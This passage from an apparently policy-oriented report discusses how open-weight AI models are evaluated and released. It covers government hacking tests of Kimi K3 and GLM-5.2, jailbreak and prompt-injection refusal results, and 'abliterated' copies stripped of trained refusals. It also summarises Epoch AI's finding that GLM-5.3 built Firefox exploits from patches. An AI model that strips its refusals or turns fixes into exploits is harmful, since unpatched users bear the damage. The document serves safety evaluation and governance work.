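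Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The score of 0 out of 41 also doesn't prove that K3 cannot achieve arbitrary code execution, because a model with a 5% chance on each flaw would still fail on all 41 about one time in eight. TechInformed, a technology news site, says that the later steps of the network attack take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

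K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Since K3 was already cooperating, removing its refusals would probably have changed these scores very little. Further training in hacking might have changed them more, but UK AISI and CAISI reported no test of an altered version. Their work covered only hacking, so it does not help judge whether K3 could assist with a biological weapon.

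The institutes acknowledged other limits. They called the results preliminary and said the way K3 was hosted had restricted which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it relied on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route in that its designers had deliberately included. The institutes also switched off the filters around the American models to measure the models' full abilities. The public gets those models with the filters on, so the comparison overstates what most attackers could get from them.

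Moonshot had four days to act on these findings. That was too little time to retrain K3 on filtered data, and users could have removed any extra refusals. The only useful response was to postpone the release. Forkast, a news site, reports that the weights were posted on Hugging Face on 27 July, so Moonshot kept to its timetable. Defenders got a few days' warning, enough for a large security team to change its priorities but probably not for a hospital to update its systems.

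Besides the short notice, neither institute could order a company in Beijing to wait, and they made no recommendation about the release. Moonshot also had no published rule linking a test result to a delay. Had it promised in June to postpone the release if K3 completed the network attack even once, the same assessment would have required a decision. Without such a rule, Moonshot could take reassurance from K3 trailing the closed models, even though a critic could be alarmed that it had surpassed the best earlier open models.

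Earlier access can lead to fixes before release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers made such fixes after AISI and CAISI found problems in other models during pre-deployment testing. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 gives some idea of how long this takes. Z.ai published that model on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, 31 days after the release. On the same schedule, Moonshot would have had to hand over K3's weights by about 26 June, three weeks before it launched the model.

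Z.ai allowed more time for its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company announced a two-week delay in publishing the model's weights so that it could test the model and strengthen its controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, security partners that Z.ai had vetted took part in the evaluation. CAISI spent more than two weeks on GLM-5.2, although several teams working at once can do more in the same time.

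### Checks on models that were already public

The weights of GLM-5.2 were already available to download when CAISI examined the model, so it could run them on its own servers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's scores on two tests to make sure it had set the model up properly. It then found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in general ability, and matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

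Whether GLM-5.2 refused a hacking request depended on how CAISI put it. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack but state no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It resisted all 31 of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried that hide hijacking instructions in emails, documents or calendar entries.

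According to The Next Web, SaferAI tested the same model and got no refusals in hacking or dual-use biology. That appears to contradict CAISI's result on the 30 malicious requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI set technical tasks more like those in ExploitBench. A real attacker can leave out the malicious purpose, so the tasks that the model did not refuse are the better guide to misuse.

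Small differences in set-up also matter. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report but 24% in the joint assessment of K3. That difference of nearly 3 points is large relative to K3's lead over GLM-5.2, which was only about 8 points. A developer comparing its model with a published baseline should therefore rerun the baseline in its own set-up.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured the model's ability in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, as well as its running cost, but did not report on safeguards. CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered ability and political censorship. Both are useful to a buyer, or to an official following the competition between the US and China. Of their results, the hacking scores bear most directly on whether publishing the weights was safe.

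| Evaluation | Copy tested | What it measured | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI | Hosted, before the weights were public | Hacking ability and refusals | None reported |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | Downloaded weights | General and hacking ability, hijacking, refusals | None |
| GLM-5.2, SaferAI, as reported by The Next Web | Not stated | Hacking and biology ability, refusals | None mentioned |
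| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | Run on servers CAISI controlled | Ability in five fields, cost | None reported |

CAISI states that it did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, and it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. Private testers have also used the public weights. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of a self-hosted copy, including a search for flaws in real software. The model did best on self-contained technical tasks. Self-hosting avoids a hosting provider's filters but doesn't change the weights, so any trained refusals remain.

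The omission matters more for biology than for hacking. GLM-5.2 already complied with requests to build exploits, so an "abliterated" copy, one without refusals, would probably hack about as well. But GLM-5.2 refused some biology questions, and those refusals may hide knowledge that an abliterated copy would reveal. CAISI keeps its biology questions private, but it could put them to such a copy itself. This would be a modest addition to its existing test, and readers would learn much more about the risk of an open release.

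### From testing a model to auditing a release

All of these evaluations examined a model. Brundage and colleagues define an "audit" more broadly, as outsiders with access to non-public information verifying a company's safety claims and comparing its practices with relevant standards. By this definition, CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 was a third-party assessment but not an audit, because CAISI used public weights and Z.ai's published results. The outside testers of Inkling came closer to an audit because they had early access to the model.

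An auditor of M would begin with the argument, checking whether the five tasks cover all 12 ways of misusing the model, whether M's failure on them means that a group with $1 million gains nothing, and what happens to the conclusion if someone does merge M with a biology model. An auditor can find a fatal gap in the argument without running any tests. METR's review of the gpt-oss study was partly an audit of this kind, but METR could not check the last step of the argument because it did not have OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds.

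The auditor would then look at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which people judge the whole from one part examined in isolation. M might pass every test even though its developer had no procedure for stopping the release if it had failed. An engineer might upload a later version that nobody had checked, or a commercial manager might be able to overrule the safety team just before release. The auditor might find these problems through interviews and decision records, but would not find them by testing the weights.

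*Frontier AI Auditing* covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Open release changes the work on security most. For a closed model, the auditor mainly checks whether someone could steal the weights. For M, theft matters only before publication, when it would take away the developer's choice of whether to release the model. After publication, the auditor would check that nobody has tampered with the official file.

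Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They recommend automated monitoring of fast-changing parts of a service, such as its behaviour when users send requests. An auditor cannot monitor private copies of an open model this way, but could reopen the case after particular events, such as the appearance of a method that restores deleted knowledge with fewer resources or a public derivative of M that completes one of the five tasks. The auditor could then withdraw the finding and warn hosts and users.

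### Assurance levels for an open release

Audits differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers this difference. They limit their framework to closed models and think only part of it applies to open ones, so the levels below are adapted to M.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. For M, the auditor would receive the weights before release, make altered versions and run the five tasks, but would accept the developer's account of the training data and of the tests it had already done. This would be a large improvement on the evaluations in the table above, because the auditor would test altered copies and finish before publication.

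At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. M's auditor would read the training records instead of a summary, interview the people who ran the tests, and examine how the developer would decide whether to publish. With this access, the auditor could notice if the developer had run eight attacks and reported only the six that failed.

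AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors at these levels would accept still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Open weights would help a little, since anybody can use a hash to confirm that the published file is the one the auditor examined, but the hash does not prove that the training records for that file are genuine.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally, meaning models no more than a year behind the best. Leading open-weight models are three to seven months behind, so they would qualify if the framework covered them. For the companies closest to the best, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. Leading open-weight developers should arguably have the same goal, even though their models are weaker, because they can't correct copies that others have already downloaded if a later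 audit finds a mistake, as they could with a closed model.

The developer could state the level in its claim: "An auditor at AAL-1 tested altered copies of the published file before release and took our training records on trust." Readers would learn much more from this than from "independently tested".

### Cost, capacity and false comfort

Audits cost money, and deeper audits cost more. A university group that has spent its whole grant on training a model cannot also pay for months of outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if only careful developers pay for audits, they put themselves at a disadvantage against careless ones, but expect audits to pay for themselves partly by winning over cautious customers, insurers and government buyers. This works less well for open models. Someone who downloads M for free is not a customer, so M's developer may earn little from passing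 an audit.

Most small developers would not need a full outside audit. A group whose model is well over a year behind the best falls outside the proposal. Many others adapt a large company's open model, and an audit of the original spares them part of the work, though they would still have to check their own changes. The cost falls hardest on a small organisation that trains a strong model from scratch. If it can't afford an outside check, a public institute could do the work, or the organisation could keep the weights private until someone has checked the model.

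Auditors are also scarce because few organisations combine expertise in AI evaluation, security, corporate governance and fields such as virology. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot do. They also propose accrediting auditors and legally protecting those who follow good practice.

A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is more serious for audits than for tests. The RAND survey covered 37 families of open-weight models from a period of about 16 months. If each took 22 days to test, as GLM-5.2 took CAISI, two teams could finish the 814 days of work in that period. This estimate is optimistic, because releases tend to bunch together and CAISI did not alter the model. Even so, there are few enough open models near the frontier for a few well-funded teams to test them all. An audit that involved reading a company's records and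 interviewing its staff would take much longer and require the company's agreement.

The objection that audits give false comfort is harder to answer. Auditing could become a formality, or people could mistake a narrow finding for a general guarantee. With open models, someone could also fine-tune M on hacking material and advertise the result as based on an audited model. The proposed remedies are a standard report that states the scope and level of the audit, and a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in this market growing. An audit report on an open model should also give the hash of the file examined, list the alterations the auditor tried, and state that the finding does not cover untested derivatives.

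These measures help people who read the report more than those who see only a badge on a download page. Before agreeing to the audit, M's developer and auditor could publish an agreed list of the results that would stop the release. Outsiders would then know that the developer could have failed, and could check whether it kept its word.

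## Choosing how and when to release

A developer with well-checked evidence still has to choose who gets the model and in what form. The developer could keep Model M on its own servers, give it to ten laboratories or publish it on Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues suggest that it is often more useful to ask which route suits a model than whether to release it at all. That is fair for most models, but a developer who only compares routes may overlook the option of not releasing the model.

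### Five release options

| Option | Evidence it yields | Control that remains | Benefits of openness it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | How people use and misuse the unaltered model | Monitoring, filters, bans, withdrawal | Research by prompting; defenders can search their own software for flaws |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train the model to do, and how its refusals hold up | The same, plus limits on training | Customisation, but no local copies |
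| Vetted access on the developer's machines | What experts find when they examine or alter the model | Choice of users, logs, withdrawal | Safety research and outside scrutiny, for a few |
| Gated download | What approved users find with their own tools | Choice of first recipients, contract terms | Local use and any alteration, for approved users |
| Public weights | Whatever anyone chooses to report | None over existing copies | All of them |

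Thinking Machines recommends that developers offer monitored public access for a period before releasing the weights, so they can see patterns of misuse that might grow once the controls are gone. They will probably not see the worst misuse, because someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights.

With hosted fine-tuning, users bring their own data and training methods while the weights stay with the provider. Thinking Machines argues that this provides most of the benefits of openness. The company sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has an interest in that view, and the argument doesn't hold for a hospital that cannot send its records to an outside server. Users can also train away a model's refusals, but a provider that notices can delete the altered model and close the account.

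One form of vetted access is the sandbox, an isolated environment in which researchers work with a model without receiving the raw weights (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Thinking Machines wants vetted safety researchers to have "white-box" access, which lets them inspect and change the model's internals. It points out that researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights. These arrangements cost money to run, and the developer chooses who gets access, so it could exclude its sharpest critics.

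Özcan and colleagues cite dbGaP and the UK Biobank as precedents for gated downloads, since both give sensitive biomedical data only to approved researchers and hold them to security standards. Contracts alone are weak protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. A single leak also makes the gate useless, so a developer should want nearly as much evidence before sending the weights to hundreds of people as before publishing them. Sharing them with ten laboratories that have secure servers is less risky.

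### Thinking Machines' staged plan

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages and gives each stage a purpose:

- Defenders get early hosted access to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave first to a small group of trusted organisations under the name Project Glasswing.
- Vetted defenders get fine-tuning, so that they can build protective tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
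- Vetted safety researchers get white-box access to study how the model fails and how dangerous it could become.
- The public gets monitored use.

The company may later publish the weights, but the plan does not commit it to doing so. At each step it would choose the most open option the evidence supports, considering both the model and the "ecosystem", meaning the defences of the society that receives it. A model too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough to publish if those defences improve.

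The plan doesn't yet say what evidence moves a model to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what change in capability or accessibility should pause the release, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. Until the company answers these questions, "the most open option the evidence supports" leaves it almost complete discretion. Given the same scores, a manager who tolerates more doubt could release the weights publicly, while another could allow only monitored use.

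The first and third questions have workable answers for a model with a precise safety claim. M's developer could require that altered copies fail all five of its tasks in 90 runs each, and stop if any copy succeeds. Readiness is harder to measure. For hacking, one possible measure is the share of flaws found by early defenders that have been fixed on most users' machines. A developer would need that figure from software makers, and it would not cover flaws the defenders missed.

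Delay also has drawbacks. Thinking Machines notes that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant, and that each time access is expanded to help defenders, more people could misuse the model.

### The tiered proposal in "Beyond the Binary"

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose releasing models more openly the safer they are shown to be. Most models would stay fully open. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefit would be available only to credentialed researchers, through verified downloads or sandboxes.

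The main difference from Thinking Machines' plan is that people outside the company would set the thresholds. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Under the proposal, some future models may not fit any safe tier, and most of the world would then go without them.

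Özcan and colleagues compare two releases from 2025 to show why developers need common thresholds. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that general scores are a poor guide to knowledge of weapons. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but there was no shared test that could have settled the question.

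The proposal sets no thresholds itself. It says formal international standards move too slowly for AI and notes that the national institutes have different priorities.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 between its announcement on 14 August 2026 and the release of the weights, which Z.ai had planned for two weeks later. Axios describes a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. But van Weelie (2026), in *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3*, reports that customers could use the model from the first day through Z.ai's paid Coding Plan and its ZCode agent. Tse and colleagues say that vetted partners got access first, followed by broader access and then the release of the weights. All three accounts could be true if the partners got access before 14 August.

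The weights came out on 25 August, three days ahead of the deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The delay therefore lasted 11 days.

Z.ai published test scores and a public list of software flaws before it released the weights. Its documentation, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities but was surprised by how quickly it improved. Z.ai's models had also found 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects with the help of Chinese security teams. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity, whereas Axios described over 1,000 as critical or high.

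My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws at launch and kept the rest under embargo while it notified the projects. The maintainers are unlikely to have fixed all the undisclosed flaws in 11 days, and after that anyone with enough hardware could run the same model over the same code. Z.ai did offer to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which may have helped some of them catch up on repairs.

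The model card released with the weights, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives results on 16 benchmarks, three of them for hacking, and explains how Z.ai ran the tests. It includes no results from the safety evaluation that had justified the delay, so readers can't tell what the company learned or changed while it waited.

GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since 16 June. Z.ai more than doubled the ExploitBench score through further training alone. Few groups could match that effort, but it shows how much a well-resourced team can add to a base model that has already been released. A worst-case evaluation of GLM-5.2 would have had to account for gains of this size.

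The release was still more careful than publishing the weights at launch. Its main weakness was that Z.ai announced how long the final stage would last, but neither Axios nor Tse and colleagues mention any result that would have kept the weights private after that.

### Epoch AI's exploit study

Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix before users receive it. Thomas, in *Firefox*, explains that attackers can use this interval, the "patch gap", to try to work out what the fix changed. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI published *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, which tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack browsers during the gap.

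The open model GLM 5.3 could develop attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that these were all the releases between 17 September and 26 October, and that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop. A person only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of work.

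The six successes are not fully independent, because each also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found again every time. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Without that flaw, the visible repairs might not have been enough. Still, it is serious for a downloadable model to find an unknown flaw in a major browser even once.

There had been some warning from closed models. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Attackers used to be much slower. The same post cites a 2020 analysis by security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

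Anthropic later tested the GLM-5.3 family itself. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into an attack, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. Building the attack cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. The two results do not conflict, because this problem was easier than the one Epoch AI set for Chrome.

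*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August account of the launch, suggested that open models might be less dangerous than people feared, partly because Kimi K3 had done poorly in government tests. Epoch AI's result weakens that argument, at least for software whose fixes are visible early. Chrome resisted, which shows that the danger still depends heavily on the target.

### How long a head start defenders need

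Defenders need time to find and repair existing software flaws, ship the update and get people to install it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding takes two weeks, repair three, shipping four and installation eight. The total is 17 weeks, and a delay of 11 days would not cover the search. A developer could ask its early partners for real numbers. It should focus on the slowest step, which for hospitals and small firms is probably installation.

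A strong team with early access to a model can find many vulnerabilities, but may still miss some. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the team found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The team had been using frontier models since February, and it wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Yet in the autumn GLM-5.3 could still find an unpublished flaw. The flaw may have been new, but if it was old, the team had missed it during months of work with a stronger model.

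A longer delay would not have prevented the rest of Epoch AI's result. All six Firefox releases came after Z.ai had published the weights, and every later repair opens another gap. If a model needs only 12 to 48 hours, software makers have to deliver repairs faster or reveal less about them beforehand. Thomas describes how Mozilla plans to reveal less. It will schedule some repairs so that fixes for different layers of the browser's defences are less often exposed at the same time, and it already keeps certain tests private until the update is released.

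A head start therefore has to give software makers enough time to fix a list of old flaws and change how they ship repairs. For a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, that suggests a head start of months, though no study has measured how long is needed.

Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Defenders who could use those models therefore already had months of warning, and Z.ai's 11 days added only 5% or 6%. For a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project without access to those models, the 11 days may have been the whole warning. A developer of open models can do more good by including such maintainers in the early stages of a release than by giving large security companies another two weeks.

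### What written release policies commit developers to

A release policy is useful to outsiders if it names the test, the person who decides and the result that would mean no. Three developers have described at least part of this:

| Policy or practice | Test for publishing weights | Who decides | Is "do not release" possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss in 2025 | Altered model stays below the "High" danger level and adds little to existing open models | OpenAI | Yes, and it delayed the release once |
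| Thinking Machines, 2026 | Release adds no material risk beyond existing open models | The company, with no named person | Yes, it may hold a model at an earlier stage |
| Z.ai and Concordia AI framework, 2026 | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including for likely altered versions | The developer | Yes, it suspends release if the model crosses a red line |

OpenAI said it would check its planned open model against its Preparedness Framework, and later postponed the release, citing safety concerns. This delay is the best evidence that a written test can affect a release decision. Özcan and colleagues thought the case might set an important precedent, but pointed out that the framework was voluntary and internal, with no outside oversight.

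The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI cites the GLM-5.3 release as a past example, so the published version came too late to govern that release. Its red zone means only that a model should not be released yet. This allows for a permanent refusal but doesn't require anyone to declare one.

Other developers had committed to less. When Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025, Meta had a safety framework but had not published an assessment of its open Llama 4 models against it, and the framework did not commit Meta to any public disclosure. Meta now has version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so this criticism applies to its practice in 2025. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type, with no further testing of capabilities. Zhang found no description of an adversary in Nvidia's policy and little from DeepSeek. Moonshot had no public rule for delaying Kimi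 K3.

Even the better policies leave the developer to decide whether its own model is safe to release, usually after it has paid for the training and announced a launch. A company can still constrain that decision by writing down, before it sees the evaluation results, which findings would stop the release.

### A release decision record

A stop condition is a result, fixed in advance, that obliges a named person to halt the release. It should be something an outsider could observe, such as "an altered copy completes the 32-step network attack once in ten runs", rather than "unacceptable cyber risk". The developer should also say who can overrule the stop, because commercial pressure will lead somebody to ask for that.

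M's developer could put the whole decision on one page. The people, dates and results here are imaginary:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model M, version 1.0, with the file hash given in the audit report; 2 March 2027 |
| Decision | Ten vetted laboratories may use and alter M on our servers. The weights stay private for now. |
| Claim | Publishing the weights would not enable any group of up to 30 people, with $1 million and six months, to make a biological weapon that it could not have made with the models and tools public on 1 January 2027. |
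| Evidence | Our strongest altered version failed each of the five tasks in all 90 runs. An auditor made its own altered versions, which also failed, but took our training records on trust. |
| Gaps | Nobody has merged M with the strongest public biology model. The most expensive attack on our data filter cost $60,000. |
| Dissent | The head of engineering would publish now, because outside researchers would find problems faster than ten laboratories. Our biosecurity adviser would not publish at all, because she doubts that five tasks cover every route to a weapon. |
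| Condition for publishing | A merged version and a version from a $1 million attack both fail all five tasks, in 90 runs each, and the auditor confirms it. |
| Stop conditions | Any altered copy completes a task; a laboratory finds a route to a weapon that the tasks do not cover; or the file changes after the audit. |
| Decision-maker | Hanna Virtanen, managing director. Only the board can overrule a stop, and it must publish its reasons. |
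| Review | 1 June 2027, or within seven days of a stop. If the tests are unfinished by then, the weights stay private. |

The two dissents conflict, but the developer can act without resolving them. It does have to record them before the outcome is known, because people tend to remember afterwards that they agreed with whatever turned out well. The adviser's doubt also led to a stop condition, which gives the ten laboratories a reason to look for routes that the tests missed.

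The record would need small changes before publication, such as withholding details of the attack on the filter. The developer also needs to find any successful altered copy during the earlier stages, while stopping the release would still work.

The last line of the record may matter most in practice. M will not be released on 1 June unless someone has finished the tests and Virtanen signs, whereas the announced plan for GLM-5.3 was to publish when the time ran out.

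## Deciding when several organisations share a model

The release record for Model M names one managing director, Hanna Virtanen, who can refuse to publish and has to explain her decision if it was wrong. When several organisations train a model together, each may hold a copy of the weights, and it may be nobody's job to refuse publication on behalf of the rest.

### How testing falls between the members

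Suppose five organisations build M together. A university collects the training data and filters out hazardous biology. A national computing centre lends its machines, and a start-up trains the model. A telecoms company pays most of the bills and puts its name on the model. A biosecurity institute designs the five tasks and runs the tests.

In March the institute tests M, which fails all five tasks as hoped. In May the start-up adds a batch of scientific papers to improve M's answers. It assumes the university has filtered them, but the university has never seen them. The institute doesn't retest M because it thinks its work ended in March. Each member has done what it promised, but when the telecoms company announces in June that M has been independently tested, nobody has tested the file the public downloads.

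Incentives make this worse, because the member that runs a test spends its own money and time while all five share the benefit. Each would therefore rather another member did it. A member that finds a problem a week before the launch also has to disappoint its four partners.

Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes a draft scheme for learning from AI incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). After an incident, reviewers would ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner had invalidated controls that others assumed were working. A consortium can ask this before release, when the answer is more useful. Its members would record who did each part of the work, who checked it and which version of the file they checked.

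### Groups that build models and groups that don't

A consortium that trains a model has to decide whether to publish it. Many other AI coalitions never face that decision, because they make tools, write standards or lobby governments. Under its charter, the Coalition for Secure AI develops and shares methods for keeping AI secure (CoSAI, 2024). The AI Alliance, which promotes open development of AI, consists of two linked non-profits and keeps its governance light so that collaborators can run projects in their own way. Light governance suits researchers sharing a dataset, but for a model as capable as M, it could leave the release decision to the people who most want to release it.

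A standards body can still help a consortium. In June the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications for checking AI products. A supplier that shows its component meets a specification can pass the evidence on to customers, who don't have to repeat the work. For example, M's university could document its filter once, and every partner could rely on the result. But that evidence would cover only the data the university had filtered, not the papers the start-up added in May or what M can do once all the parts are working together.

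People can easily mistake a developer's membership of a coalition for the coalition's approval of its model. If a model's developers advertise that they belong to a security alliance, a hospital thinking of using the model should ask whether anyone in the alliance examined it, because the alliance will usually have had no reason to.

### What the members have to agree

The members have to agree on who can sign for the group. A contract between them is the cheapest arrangement and lets them start work within weeks, but an outsider with a complaint then has to work out which member to approach. The members can instead appoint one of themselves as lead. The lead already has staff, insurance and assets, though it may also be the member most eager to publish. A new company or non-profit can own the weights and employ someone to run the safety work. It takes longer to set up, and it gives the public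 little protection unless the members give it enough money to pay a claim.

Someone also has to own the safety case, which means keeping the whole argument up to date and withdrawing it if it fails. A single owner with signed contributions from the others seems better than dividing the case by task, even though the university knows its filter best. Clymer and colleagues' method ends with the risk from all the parts acting together, and nobody covers that if each member writes only its own chapter. In the example, the institute is the natural owner because it earns nothing from the release, but it would need the right to demand records from the start-up.

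Deciding how much evidence each member sees is harder. If all five see everything, any of them can catch a mistake, but competitors learn one another's methods and every member holds instructions for defeating M's filter. A summary avoids both problems, but four members must then rely on whoever wrote it. As a compromise, each member could nominate one reviewer who sees all the evidence under a confidentiality agreement and reports only conclusions. Every member should also have the right to test the exact file proposed for release.

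The members should set aside money for tests before training starts, because training often runs over budget and testing comes last. M's filter still has to be tested with an attack that costs $1 million. An equal split would be $200,000 each, which the telecoms company could easily afford but the university might not have. Sharing the cost in proportion to each member's budget is fairer, but the company might then pay $700,000 and expect to choose the tester. The members can avoid this by paying into a common fund and letting the owner of the safety case choose the tester.

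Members may also have a financial interest in the result. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to closed models. In a consortium that included a chip maker and a closed-model company, the first would gain from publishing and the second from delay. Excluding both from the vote is the cleanest solution, but in some groups every member has an interest and nobody would be left to vote. If members only declare their interests, everyone can vote, but they have to judge how far to trust each other, so an outside test of the disputed point matters more.

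A member that leaves may take the weights with it. The agreement can require the member to delete its copy, but nobody can prove that it kept no other. The agreement can instead let the member keep its copy but remain bound by the group's decision on release. This is more realistic, but it depends on a court enforcing the agreement in time. Giving out fewer copies avoids much of this problem. If each of five holders has a 2% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. The members could instead work on a single secure server and encrypt the finished file with a key split into five pieces, any four of which unlock it. A departing member could then not publish the file alone. The start-up training the model would still have handled the unencrypted weights, so the group has to trust it more than the other members.

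Finally, the members have to decide what they owe one another if something goes wrong. Many research groups funded by the European Union start from a template contract called DESCA, which caps each partner's liability to the others unless it caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. Without a cap, a university might refuse to join, since one mistake could cost it more than the whole project was worth. To discourage concealment, a consortium could add that a member who hides a failed test loses the protection of the cap. The cap does not limit what outsiders can claim from members.

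### Voting on a failed test

Suppose M is ready and the university and the institute each report that an altered copy completed one of the five tasks. The other three members want to publish. Under a simple majority they win three to two, and M is released despite two failed tests. A two-thirds rule requires four votes out of five, so the two objectors can block the release. If any member can veto publication over a failed test, one objector is enough to block it.

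Whether M is published can depend on how the two-thirds majority is counted and how the motion is worded. DESCA's default is two-thirds of the votes cast, so if the institute's delegate misses the meeting, three votes out of four (75%) are enough to publish M. Requiring two-thirds of all members prevents this, because an absence then has the same effect as a vote against. If the telecoms company has already announced a date and the members vote on whether to cancel it, the objectors need four votes and have only two.

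The rules also differ in how often they stop a dangerous model and how often they stop a safe one by mistake. Suppose each member runs its own test, independently of the others, and votes according to the result. Each test has a 40% chance of revealing that a dangerous M is dangerous, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when M is safe. These numbers are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Rule | When two of five report a failed test | Chance of stopping a dangerous M | Chance of stopping a safe M |
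|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | M is published | 32% | 0.1% |
| Two-thirds of all members | M stays private | 66% | 2% |
| Veto by any one member | M stays private | 92% | 23% |
| Veto, if an outside laboratory confirms the failure | M stays private unless the laboratory confirms neither failure | 89% | 1% |

The last row assumes that the laboratory reproduces 90% of real failures and 5% of false alarms. Under that assumption, the rule stops nearly as many dangerous models as a plain veto, with far fewer false alarms, but the decision has to wait for the laboratory to finish.

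A plain veto is also open to abuse, since a member with a competing model could object indefinitely. To limit this, the agreement can require that a veto rest on a recorded result from the file proposed for release, and that the member give its method to the laboratory within, say, seven days. M stays private until the laboratory reports. DESCA's veto allows partners to block decisions that would seriously harm their own interests, so a consortium needs a different clause to protect people outside it.

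The table's figures depend on five separate tests. If the other four members rely on the institute's test, all five votes contain the same information, and no voting rule can raise the chance of stopping a dangerous M above 40%. Paying for a second independent test may therefore do more good than negotiating at length over majorities.

The members can also avoid some of these votes by agreeing on stop conditions in advance, as in M's decision record. They would then not need to vote on whether a failed test counts, and could spend the meeting deciding how to respond.

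### Five consortia that build models

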